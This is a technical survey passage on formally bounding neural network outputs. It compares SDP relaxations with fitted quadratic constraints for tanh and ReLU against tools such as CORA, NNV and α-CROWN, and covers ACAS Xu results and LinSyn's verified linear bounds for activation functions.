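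## Gains and costs on tanh networks

To measure how much fitted constraints tighten a bound, Khalife and colleagues solved the same SDP on tanh networks with random weights using two sets of constraints, keeping everything else the same. One set was their verified family of nine constraints per neuron. The other had only the two generic constraints, y(x − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0.

Khalife and colleagues generated 100 networks for each of 27 architectures, which covered every combination of 10, 20 or 40 inputs; 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers; and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Every network had two outputs, and every input could be anywhere in [−1, 1]. A narrower interval between the lower and upper bounds on an output is a better result.

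With the generic constraints, the intervals were on average 38.7% to 94.8% wider than with the fitted constraints, depending on the architecture. Switching to the fitted constraints makes an interval that is 38.7% wider about 28% narrower, and one that is 94.8% wider about 49% narrower.

The gain generally increased with depth. For networks with 40 inputs and 16 neurons per layer, the generic intervals were 38.7% wider with two hidden layers and 93.3% wider with six.

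### Comparison with other tools

Khalife and colleagues also ran three existing tools on the same networks. CORA encloses each layer's possible values in a zonotope, a symmetric polytope that is easy to compute with when taking weighted sums. NNV uses star sets, which are more general polytopes. Like CROWN, α-CROWN carries linear bounds through the network, but it also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the result. In these tests it did so over 20 steps.

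The table shows how much wider each method's intervals were than those of the SDP with fitted constraints. A negative number means the method's intervals were narrower.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Generic SDP | NNV | CORA | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | +15.8% | −1.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | +10.7% | −24.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7% | +68.8% | +25.1% | +2.0% |
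| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +22.4% | +10.1% |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7% | +35.5% | +15.7% | +2.6% |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3% | +61.4% | +10.0% | −13.8% |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +22.7% | +18.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +29.1% | +24.8% |

In seven of these eight rows, the SDP with generic constraints gave the widest intervals. So an SDP is not always tighter than the simpler methods, and on tanh networks it needed better constraints to compete with them.

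Across all 27 architectures, NNV's intervals were 35.5% to 103.8% wider than those computed with the fitted constraints, and CORA's were 10.0% to 36.4% wider.

Whether the SDP or α-CROWN gave narrower intervals depended on the width of the network. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were narrower than the SDP's by 7.9% on average and by up to 24.5%. With 64 neurons per layer, the SDP's intervals were narrower on every architecture, by up to about 21% (equivalently, α-CROWN's were up to 26.6% wider).

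### Running time

The next table gives the average time per network in seconds for four of the architectures.

| Inputs, layers, neurons per layer | Fitted SDP | Generic SDP | NNV | CORA | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 16 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.013 | 3.35 |
| 40, 6, 16 | 6.29 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 0.028 | 22.4 |
| 40, 2, 64 | 17.7 | 2.55 | 1.79 | 0.040 | 3.29 |
| 40, 6, 64 | 378 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 0.123 | 21.7 |

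Each network required four SDPs, one for each end of its two output intervals, so the 378 seconds for the largest networks come to about 95 seconds per SDP. Compared with the generic constraints, the fitted family took 21 times as long and made the intervals 46% narrower.

α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor in Google's cloud and the other methods on a Windows machine with an Intel Core i9 processor, so its times are only roughly comparable with theirs. Even so, neither it nor the fitted SDP was clearly the better choice. In seven of the eight architectures in the first table, the slower of the two gave the narrower intervals.

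CORA is a strong choice when a rough bound is enough. On the largest networks, its intervals were 29% wider than the fitted SDP's, but it computed them about 3,000 times faster.

### A trained aircraft controller

Results on a trained network matter more than results on networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. Khalife and colleagues tested the trained 27-input controller mentioned earlier, which flies a fixed-wing aircraft and has two layers of 64 tanh neurons. Its inputs are normalised measurements in [−1, 1]. They bounded its four control actions in 180 directions in each of two planes.

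The gain was much smaller here. On average, the SDP's bounds were 6.4% tighter than NNV's and 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. On random networks with the same hidden layers, its intervals were about 40% narrower than NNV's, and 2% (for 10 inputs) or 16% (for 40 inputs) narrower than α-CROWN's. The first figures are for bounds in single directions and the second are for the widths of whole intervals, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

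Khalife and colleagues do not report a generic SDP result for the controller, so it is unclear whether the fitted constraints helped less on this network or whether all the methods were already close to the true range.

The SDPs for the controller took 28.5 seconds in total, or 0.08 seconds per direction. NNV took 18.6 seconds, α-CROWN 3.6 and CORA 0.19. The random networks with the same hidden layers took between 2.7 and 4.4 seconds per SDP, and the paper does not explain why they took so much longer than the controller. Solving many directions in parallel might account for some of the difference, and if so, the benchmark times overstate the time the method needs in practice.

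α,β-CROWN confirmed the controller bounds, so a branch-and-bound verifier can prove bounds at least as tight on this network. The paper does not report how long the confirmation took.

### A car suspension with a saturating actuator

The fitted constraints for the saturation are also useful outside neural networks. Khalife and colleagues took an example from their earlier work, an active car suspension in which an actuator pushes against the car's movement with at most 100 newtons. The force it delivers is therefore a saturated version of the force the controller commands. They looked for an invariant ellipsoid, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, so a smaller ellipsoid gives a stronger guarantee.

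The ellipsoid of all states z with zᵀPz ≤ 1 has a volume proportional to 1/√det P. The optimisation minimises −log det P, so half the difference between two objective values is the logarithm of the ratio of the volumes. The objective was 30.95 with the fitted constraints and 41.73 with a sector constraint. Half the difference is 5.39, so the ellipsoid from the fitted constraints has about 1/220 the volume of the one from the sector constraint.

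That number makes the improvement look larger than it is, partly because these ellipsoids include extra variables from the analysis. After projection onto the system's state, the objectives are 9.71 and 14.60, which gives a volume ratio of about 11.5. The paper plots four state variables, and in four dimensions this ratio corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 along each axis. The smaller ellipsoid also lies inside the larger one in the plotted planes, so the bounds improve for every state variable shown.

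The sector in this comparison was a stronger baseline than the generic constraints in the tanh benchmark, because Khalife and colleagues had tightened it for the relevant range. However, they applied the sector to the dead zone, the part of the demanded force that the actuator cannot deliver, and the fitted constraints directly to the saturation, so some of the improvement could come from describing the actuator differently.

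### Weaknesses of the tanh benchmark

The benchmark reports only relative widths, so it does not show how close any method came to the true output interval. Suppose the true interval has width 1. If the fitted constraints give a width of 1.2 and the generic ones 2.2, the generic interval is 83% wider, and the fitted constraints have removed most of the error. The generic interval is also 83% wider if the widths are 12 and 22, but both are then nearly useless because the true width is still 1. Searching for each network's largest and smallest outputs would have helped distinguish these cases.

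The generic constraints are also a weak baseline, because much tighter hand-derived ones exist, such as the two offset sectors combined with the output bound. Those would need three constraints per neuron instead of nine, and no fitting. The ablation shows that nine good constraints beat two loose ones, but not that fitted constraints beat the best hand-derived ones.

In another respect, the benchmark may understate what fitting can do. Khalife and colleagues used the same tanh family for every neuron in every network, so even a neuron whose input stays within [−2, 2] had constraints that must hold at x = 20. Their framework allows a different family for each neuron, and the natural way to use this would be to refit on narrower intervals, but they did not test it. Refitting would require more fits and proofs, although neurons with similar preactivation bounds could share a family.

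The most important limitation is that all the competing tools made a single pass, without branch-and-bound, which can make a large difference. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 verification contest, several tools with branch-and-bound proved 139 of the ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU, but α,β-CROWN can also branch on other nonlinear functions.

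Splitting is harder for the larger tanh networks than for ACAS Xu. Halving the range of each of 40 inputs just once gives about a trillion pieces, so a verifier would have to choose its splits carefully or split the input ranges of individual neurons instead. However, α,β-CROWN can bound thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Khalife and colleagues acknowledge that branch-and-bound can reach tighter or even exact results given enough time. A fairer test would give α,β-CROWN the same 378 seconds that the SDPs took.

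### Guarantees over large input regions

*Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) gives some evidence that SDPs have an advantage when the input region is large and high-dimensional. Soletskyi and Dalrymple wanted guarantees for control systems. Such a guarantee has to cover every state in which the system may operate, a much larger set than the small neighbourhood of one image.

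One experiment compared upper bounds on the outputs of ReLU networks over a ball and a box of radius 1 with the largest output that a gradient search could find. In almost all cases, the gap was about ten times as large for α-CROWN as for the SDP.

They also proved a result about why this happens. For a box of radius ε in d dimensions and a network with random weights whose layers widen in proportion to d, the SDP bound grows no faster than ε√d as d increases. Linear bounds grow at least as fast as εd, even with one hidden layer. Roughly, a linear method adds up the neurons' separate worst cases. An SDP can also constrain the length of the whole vector of neuron outputs, which limits how many neurons can be near their worst case at once.

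The tanh benchmark fits this pattern. With two layers of 64 neurons, α-CROWN's intervals were 2.0% wider than the SDP's for 10 inputs and 18.7% wider for 40. The benchmark's input box also has radius 1, which is large enough that an SDP should do well. Soletskyi and Dalrymple expect linear bounds to be accurate enough for the small perturbations common in image classification, but Khalife and colleagues did not test small input sets on tanh networks.

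Soletskyi and Dalrymple found wider gaps for both methods on trained networks than on random ones. This is another reason to be careful about applying results from random networks to trained ones.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple then trained classifiers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and required a proof that the network classifies every point of the inner sphere correctly. Ordinary training did not produce networks with such a proof, because when a network did classify perfectly, its weights were too large for either the SDP or α-CROWN to verify it. The researchers therefore made the SDP bound a condition of training.

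| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | SDP proof | α,β-CROWN proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 91.8% | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 8 | 48 | 93.4% | 3 s | 106 s |
| 10 | 60 | 96.9% | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 40 | 240 | 91.8% | 163 s | not reported |

Branch-and-bound was as fast as the SDP with five inputs and about 3,000 times slower with ten. The comparison is biased towards the SDP because the training selected networks that an SDP could verify. The approach worked worse on a box than on a ball, with accuracy falling quickly as the number of inputs grew.

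Control benchmarks are still too small for this advantage to matter. Two benchmarks in the 2026 contest, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, require proofs over whole regions of a control system's states, but they have at most six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 92 of their tasks.

### Size compared with current verifiers

The largest tanh networks in the benchmark have 384 neurons and about 23,600 parameters. The largest contest network that Ladner and colleagues list is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. The closest match to tanh is the sigmoid, the same curve shifted and rescaled. The contest's distribution-shift benchmark uses sigmoid networks with 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, and six tools solved all 72 of its tasks.

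These comparisons need care because a large network can be easy to verify if its inputs barely change. In some of the VGGNet16 properties only one pixel changes, while every input in the tanh benchmark can vary over its full range. But the difference in scale is too great for input ranges alone to explain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons by splitting its weights between two graphics processors. The SDP matrix for that network would have about 35 billion distinct entries, compared with 90,525 for the largest tanh networks.

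Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are difficult for every current method. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for two image transformers, which have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and tests its method on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including the small language model TinyBERT.

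*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models up to GPT-2 (124 million parameters), where it certifies the next token for 40% of 50 samples when the perturbation is at most 0.002. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 gave false certificates in testing. Its certificates are therefore not proofs in the sense used for the tanh bounds.

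Much of the difficulty Liu and colleagues address comes from the attention layers, which multiply pairs of variables. Linear methods have to enclose each product between planes. A product z = qk is already a quadratic equation, so an SDP could include it exactly, without fitting anything. But attention also contains softmax, which is not quadratic, and even a small transformer has far more intermediate values than the SDPs in the tanh benchmark could handle.

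## ReLU networks, whose constraints need no fitting

Better constraints narrowed the tanh intervals by up to half, but for ReLU there is nothing to fit. Three inequalities describe its graph exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y(x-y) \ge 0.$$

The first two constraints make both y and y − x nonnegative, so their product cannot be negative. The third constraint prevents the product from being positive, so one of the factors is zero. The two cases are the two arms of the ReLU graph: if y = 0, then y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0, and if y = x, then y ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 0.

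For a ReLU neuron, the difference w = y − x equals max(0, −x), the size of the input's negative part. The three inequalities then mean that y and w are nonnegative and that yw = 0.

A fitted quadratic might still seem useful. For example, the parabola constraint (x + 1)²/4 − y ≥ 0 is valid for ReLU and touches the graph at x = −1 and x = 1. But

$$\tfrac14(x+1)^2-y = y(x-y)+\tfrac14(2y-x-1)^2.$$

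The first term on the right is one of the three constraints, and the second is a square, which the SDP can add by itself. The parabola therefore doesn't help a verifier that already has all three constraints.

The same is true of every quadratic that is valid for all real x, as long as the multiplier of y(x − y) may have either sign. Either sign is safe because this term is zero on the graph. When the quadratic is written in terms of y and w, the coefficient of yw does not matter, and the rest is a quadratic in y on one arm and a quadratic in w on the other. Each is a sum of squares plus a nonnegative multiple of y or w, and the two sums of squares can be combined into one because the yw coefficient is free.

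### What the SDP still loses

The constraints describe each neuron exactly, so the looseness must come from elsewhere. Khalife and colleagues attribute it mainly to treating neurons as independent and to preactivation bounds that are too wide.

In the two-neuron example, treating the neurons as independent left the SDP bound at 2.41, above the true maximum of 2. Adding one product constraint from the doubly non-negative relaxation, w₁w₂ ≥ 0, gives

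$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{16}{3}-f^2 ={}& 4(1-u_1^2)+\tfrac43(1-u_2^2)+4w_1w_2\\
&-4(y_1w_1+y_2w_2)+3\left(y_1-y_2-\tfrac43u_2\right)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The terms y₁w₁ and y₂w₂ are zero and the others are nonnegative, so f is at most 4/√3, or about 2.31. The slope-based coupling of two neurons, from the section on hand-derived constraints, would have left the bound at 2.41. For ReLU it reduces to y₁w₂ + y₂w₁ ≥ 0, and the two fictitious runs that held the bound there already satisfy this inequality.

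*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such products matter on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact, but without the requirement on products, its relative error typically ranged from 243 to 51,000.

Earlier SDP methods, which lack some of these products but use preactivation bounds, did far better than that. Their median errors were still orders of magnitude larger than those of the SDP with all the products, so good bounds make up for only some of the missing coupling.

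### Every quadratic constraint on several ReLUs

One can keep adding valid products to the list. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full list of constraints that contain only terms of degree two for repeated ReLU, the function that applies ReLU to every entry of a vector.

Their answer uses copositivity. A symmetric matrix S is copositive if zᵀSz ≥ 0 for every vector z whose entries are all nonnegative. This is a weaker requirement than having no negative eigenvalues, which demands the same inequality for every z. For example, the matrix

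$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

gives 2z₁z₂, which is nonnegative when z₁ and z₂ are, although the matrix has an eigenvalue of −1.

Let x now be the vector of inputs to n ReLU neurons and y the vector of their outputs. A constraint with a 2n×2n matrix M has the form

$$\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\end{bmatrix}^{\mathsf T}M\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\end{bmatrix}\ge 0.$$

For each diagonal matrix D with entries 1 and −1, define

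$$M_D=\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}^{\mathsf T}M\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}.$$

There are 2ⁿ such matrices D, one for each pattern of signs. By the theorem, repeated ReLU satisfies the constraint for every x exactly when all 2ⁿ matrices M_D are copositive.

The proof starts by writing any x as x = Dz, where D is the diagonal matrix of the signs of x's entries and z is the vector of their absolute values. Multiplying z by ½(I + D) keeps the entries where the sign is positive and replaces the others with zero, so y = ½(I + D)z. The left-hand side of the constraint is therefore zᵀM_D z, which is nonnegative if M_D is copositive. Conversely, if some M_D is not copositive, there is a nonnegative z with zᵀM_D z < 0, and setting x = Dz gives a true input-output pair that violates the constraint.

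The product w₁w₂ shows why the theorem needs copositivity. If both inputs are negative, w₁w₂ equals z₁z₂, whose matrix is copositive but has a negative eigenvalue. For the other three sign patterns, the product is zero. Requiring all four matrices to have no negative eigenvalues would therefore reject this valid constraint.

Even the complete set cannot distinguish ReLU from the flipped ReLU, min(0, x), whose graph is the ReLU graph rotated 180 degrees about the origin. For instance, ReLU passes through (3, 3) and the flipped version through (−3, −3). Changing the sign of every variable leaves degree-two terms unchanged, so any constraint made only of such terms that allows one function also allows the other.

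Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that these two are the only functions that satisfy the complete set when there are at least two neurons. The proof needs two because it compares different neurons. With a single neuron, the identity function y = x also satisfies every such constraint. A network SDP can rule out the flipped ReLU with the linear constraint y ≥ 0, which it can include because the vector v contains the constant 1.

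The method extends to some other activation functions. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, again needs 2ⁿ conditions. MaxMin, which returns the larger and the smaller of two inputs, needs only two, both ordinary eigenvalue conditions. MaxMin is linear on each side of the line where its inputs are equal, so each side gives one quadratic form to check. Changing the signs of both inputs leaves a quadratic form unchanged, so checking each form on its own side is equivalent to checking it on the whole plane.

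### A Lipschitz bound that matches the samples

The complete set also has a version that compares two runs of the same network, as a Lipschitz bound requires. Two runs of n neurons count as 2n neurons, so the number of conditions rises to 4ⁿ. These constraints can validly link different neurons across the two runs, which was the purpose of the false LipSDP constraint.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the complete set of constraints on a network with three inputs, three ReLU neurons in two layers, and two outputs. The standard constraints, one for each neuron, gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528. The complete set lowered it to 1.1817 but took 3.6 seconds to compute instead of 0.3. Across ten million random pairs of inputs, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was also 1.1817, so the bound is tight to four decimals. But the complete set requires 64 conditions for three neurons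 and would require about a million for ten.

### A cheaper version of the complete set

Even without comparing two runs, the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network would require 2³⁰⁰ conditions. Testing a single matrix for copositivity is also co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The usual substitute is to try to write the matrix as S + N, where S has no negative eigenvalues and N has no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, and an SDP can search for one. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows has this form, but some larger ones do not.

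To avoid the 2ⁿ conditions, Khalife and colleagues use a class of constraints with only one. It combines the equations yᵢwᵢ = 0, with multipliers of either sign, and

$$\begin{bmatrix}w\\y\end{bmatrix}^{\mathsf T}Q\begin{bmatrix}w\\y\end{bmatrix}\ge 0$$

for any copositive 2n×2n matrix Q. The constraint is valid because all the entries of w and y are nonnegative. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that adding the slope-based couplings to this class would gain nothing.

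They also compared the class with the complete set on a feedback system containing four ReLUs, replacing copositivity with the S + N test in both cases. They increased the strength of the ReLUs' effect on the system until the SDP could no longer prove stability. With the smaller class, this happened at a strength of about 0.70, and with the complete set at about 1.10. (*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends constraints of this type so that they can link a neuron's values at different times, which is useful for such systems.)

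The S + N test explains the difference better than Vahedi Noori and colleagues' view that the smaller class omits valid constraints. With exact copositivity in place of that test, the two classes are the same except in limiting cases. Suppose a set of fictitious runs, like the pair in the two-neuron example, satisfies every copositive constraint on average. Then there is another set with the same average products in which all the yᵢ and wᵢ are nonnegative. Each product yᵢwᵢ is then nonnegative and averages zero, so it is zero in every run, and every run obeys ReLU. With four neurons, the complete set tests 4×4 matrices, for which S + N is exact, while the smaller class tests one 8×8 matrix, for which it is not.

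One matrix Q for a whole network would still take too much computation, so Khalife and colleagues divide the neurons into blocks and give each block its own Q. In their ACAS Xu tests, each block has at most ten neurons and its Q has at most 20 rows. In a network of 300 neurons, 30 blocks of ten link 1,350 of the 44,850 pairs of neurons, or about 3%, so the choice of blocks matters. Blocks can follow the order of the neurons, crossing from one layer to the next, or group neurons in a layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. Khalife and colleagues describe both options but do not compare them.

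### Removing neurons and tightening their bounds

Preactivation bounds can show that a neuron never switches between its two arms. If its input is never positive, its output is always zero, and the verifier can delete it together with its weights. If its input is never negative, the neuron is linear, with y = x. Only the remaining neurons, called unstable, need ReLU constraints. Pruning the others makes the SDP smaller. It also tightens the bound, because the relaxation then treats those neurons exactly.

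For an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the inequalities y(u − y) ≥ 0 and w(−l − w) ≥ 0 are also valid. Together with yw = 0 and squares, they produce every quadratic constraint that holds on the interval, so a bounded domain requires no fitting either. Khalife and colleagues' example includes the first inequality but has the weaker (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 in place of the second. Using the second inequality instead might tighten their results a little.

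They carry polytopes from layer to layer to get tighter bounds than interval arithmetic provides. For each hidden layer, they choose a set of directions and solve an SDP for the largest value of the outputs in each direction. Two directions per neuron give its upper and lower bounds. Further directions can follow the combinations of outputs that the next layer's weights amplify most, or the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. A linear program over the resulting polytope then finds the smallest and largest input to each neuron in the next layer.

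Suppose the two neurons of the running example feed a third with input y₁ + y₂ − 2.5. Interval arithmetic puts this input between −2.5 and 1.5, so the third neuron is unstable. The SDP bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.41 shows that the input is always negative, so the verifier can delete the neuron.

The SDPs for hidden layers use only the single-neuron constraints and the bounds, because Khalife and colleagues found that coupling usually helped too little there to justify the extra computation. On ACAS Xu, the neurons' intervals from the polytopes were 39.3% narrower than those from interval arithmetic in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower in the sixth. With more directions, such as those for pairs of neurons, the reduction in the sixth layer reached 96–98%.

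That last improvement takes a lot of computation. A layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs, each with four directions, and an SDP for the sixth layer took 14.2 seconds on average. If no neurons could be removed, the pairs in that layer alone would take about 19 hours, though the SDPs can run in parallel.

Deeper networks also cause numerical problems. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, studied a standard SDP for ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer. Solvers work reliably only if the SDP allows some matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. As the networks became deeper, the largest possible value of an allowed matrix's smallest eigenvalue shrank towards zero. With eight layers, a solver using 512-bit arithmetic finished at least 94% of the test problems. It finished 18% to 26% with ten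 layers and none with 16.

An always-inactive neuron left in after pruning can cause this. If the constraints force its output to be zero, every allowed matrix has a row of zeros and therefore a zero eigenvalue.

Ueda and colleagues also found that including bounds on each neuron's output as constraints made the problem worse without any benefit. This may not contradict Khalife and colleagues, who use the bounds both as constraints and for pruning. Their experiments do not separate the two uses, so pruning might account for much of the gain.

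### Output bounds on ACAS Xu

Khalife and colleagues tested three versions of the SDP on the ACAS Xu networks, using the input set of property 1. The table gives the average width of the interval for the first output.

| Method | Average width | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SDP with coupling and polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytopes |
| SDP with coupling | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
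| SDP with single-neuron constraints | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

The ratios for the other four outputs were almost the same.

Even the simplest SDP gave intervals about half as wide as α-CROWN's. This contrasts with the generic SDP's results on tanh networks, and the difference is consistent with the constraints being exact for ReLU but loose for tanh.

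Coupling narrowed the intervals by another 30% but took 29 times as long. The polytopes then narrowed them by a further 27%. With two bounds for each of five outputs, the tightest version takes about 43 minutes of solver time per network, not counting the polytopes. The single-neuron version takes 83 seconds, so it is the better choice unless it matters that the intervals be about half as wide.

### Proving the properties

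Khalife and colleagues also proved properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network to which these properties apply. Property 1 is the limit of 1500 on the first output, described earlier. Properties 3 and 4 require that the first of the five outputs is never strictly smaller than all the others.

A proof of "at least one" does not have to say which one. The SDP looks for nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λ₄, not all zero, such that

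$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lambda_i\,(f_{i+1}-f_1)\le 0$$

for every allowed input, where f₁, …, f₅ are the outputs. If all four differences were positive, the sum would be positive too, so at least one must be zero or negative. When no such weights exist for the full input set, the method splits the set and tries again on each piece. Khalife and colleagues do not report how many pieces they needed or how long the proofs took.

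Complete verifiers already settle such questions quickly. In tests by Marzari and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took 26 seconds to check property 3 on all 45 networks, about a tenth of the time the tightest SDP takes to compute one bound.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, compute exact output sets by cutting the input set wherever a neuron switches between inactive and active. The network is linear on each final piece, so the outputs from that piece form a polytope that can be computed exactly. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, but the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which limits the growth. *NNV* (2020) reports that the tool's own exact method decided property 3 for all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds on four processor cores. Its approximate method, the kind used in the comparison above, took 52 seconds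 but proved safety in only 29 of the 42 safe cases.

CORA also has a stronger mode that splits both inputs and neurons, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes. The table therefore compares widths from single passes, not the best results these tools can give.

The polytopes might be more useful inside such a verifier than as a replacement for it. Bounds computed for the whole input set remain valid on every piece of it, so a branch-and-bound verifier would need to compute them only once. When Khalife and colleagues gave their neuron bounds to α-CROWN, its output intervals became about 33% narrower. They did not test whether the bounds would save α,β-CROWN more time than the polytopes take to compute.

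## Linear and polynomial bounds built in the same way

By 2019, researchers were already fitting linear and polynomial bounds to samples and then proving that they hold. These bounds limit y by an explicit function of x, so they are easier to carry through a network than a quadratic constraint.

*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automates the derivation of linear bounds so that experts don't have to do it by hand for every new activation function. It works for functions such as Swish, which is x times the logistic sigmoid of x, and GELU, a similar curve that OpenAI used in GPT.

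### Fitting a line to the sigmoid

LinSyn takes an activation function's definition and a neuron's preactivation bounds and returns one line above the curve and one below it. Paulsen and Wang give the example of an upper line ax + b for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), on [−1, 3.5].

LinSyn first evaluates the function at evenly spaced points, here −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. It then solves a linear program, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns:

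$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{a,b}\quad & 5.625a+4.5b\\
\text{subject to}\quad & -a+b\ge 0.269, \qquad 0.25a+b\ge 0.562,\\
& 1.5a+b\ge 0.818, \qquad 2.75a+b\ge 0.940.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective is the area under the line. It equals 4.5 times the line's height at the midpoint, x = 1.25, so the program finds the line that is lowest there without passing below any sample. The solution goes through the samples on either side of the midpoint:

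$$y = 0.204x+0.511.$$

The paper prints 0.104x + 0.649 instead, but that line violates two of the constraints. At x = 1.5, for example, the line's value is 0.805 and the sigmoid's is 0.818.

The correct line is still not a valid bound, because the sigmoid rises above it between the two samples. LinSyn estimates the worst violation with a local search that follows the gradient from a promising sample. The worst point is x ≈ 0.914, where the sigmoid is 0.714 and the line is 0.698. Raising the line by the difference, about 0.016, gives

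$$y = 0.2043x+0.5271.$$

With four samples, the shifted line comes close to the best possible line, which is the tangent at the midpoint. The area between the line and the curve is 0.305 for the shifted line and 0.281 for the tangent.

### Proving the line with dReal

A local search can miss a larger violation elsewhere, so LinSyn passes the shifted line to dReal, an SMT solver that handles functions such as exp and tanh. Exact questions about such functions can be undecidable, so dReal solves a slightly easier problem. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines this problem. Given a formula and a small positive number δ, the solver must report either that the formula has no solution or that a version weakened by δ has one. The tolerance affects only the second answer, so when dReal reports no solution, that result holds for the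 original formula.

For the sigmoid, the formula states that some x in [−1, 3.5] satisfies

$$ax+b-\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \le 0.$$

If dReal finds that this has no solution, the line is above the curve everywhere on the interval. But if the line only touches the curve, or clears it by less than δ, the weakened formula has a solution and the proof fails. LinSyn uses δ = 10⁻⁷ and raises the line by 0.0000012 before the check to leave room for this tolerance. If the proof still fails, it raises the line by another 0.000001 and tries again.

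The solver uses interval arithmetic and splitting. On the whole interval, the line is at least 0.323 and the sigmoid is at most 0.971, so these bounds don't show that the line is above the sigmoid. On [3, 3.5], the line is at least 1.14, so it must be above the sigmoid there. Near x = 0.914, where the line almost touches the sigmoid, interval arithmetic alone would need pieces about five millionths wide. A smaller δ therefore usually means a longer proof, because it allows a tighter line.

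dReal could check a quadratic candidate for tanh in the same way, since q(x, tanh x) is also a function of one variable. This would avoid the polynomial band that Khalife and colleagues needed for their sum-of-squares proofs. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs that a proof assistant can check.

In principle, one query could combine the fit and the proof by asking for an a and b that work for every x. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) developed solvers for queries of this form in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*. Paulsen and Wang report that solving their problem in one step was very slow, so they kept the fit and the proof separate.

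### Treating a function as a whole

Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds in the style of CROWN. For a function without hand-derived bounds, auto_LiRPA splits the formula into simpler operations and bounds each one. With Swish, it first encloses the sigmoid between two lines and then bounds the product of x and the result. The second step ignores that both factors depend on x.

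On [−1.5, 5.5], this gives a lower line of about −0.15x − 0.5. At x = 5.5, the line is at −1.3, while Swish is 5.48. The line 1.06x − 0.38 is also a valid lower bound, and it gives 5.45 at that point. A method that samples Swish directly can find such a line because it doesn't separate the two factors.

The table shows the share of correctly classified inputs that each method certified and the total time it took for up to 100 inputs. The LSTMs are networks that process film reviews word by word. Log-log is the S-shaped function 1 − exp(−eˣ).

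| Network | auto_LiRPA | LinSyn |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 0.34 in 15 s | 0.76 in 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 in 359 s | 0.72 in 814 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 0.03 in 69 s | 0.35 in 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0.00 in 1,217 s | 0.31 in 1,163 s |
| LSTM, log-log | 0.16 in 1,072 s | 0.82 in 2,859 s |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 0.93 in 37 s | 0.91 in 1,074 s |

The last row is the exception. An ordinary LSTM multiplies functions of two different variables, so bounding the factors separately loses little.

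The gap for GELU has narrowed since these 2022 results. α-CROWN now has a hand-derived GELU bound. In a 2026 test on an MNIST network of the same size, it certified 64 of 100 images before adjusting any slopes. LinSyn certified 72.

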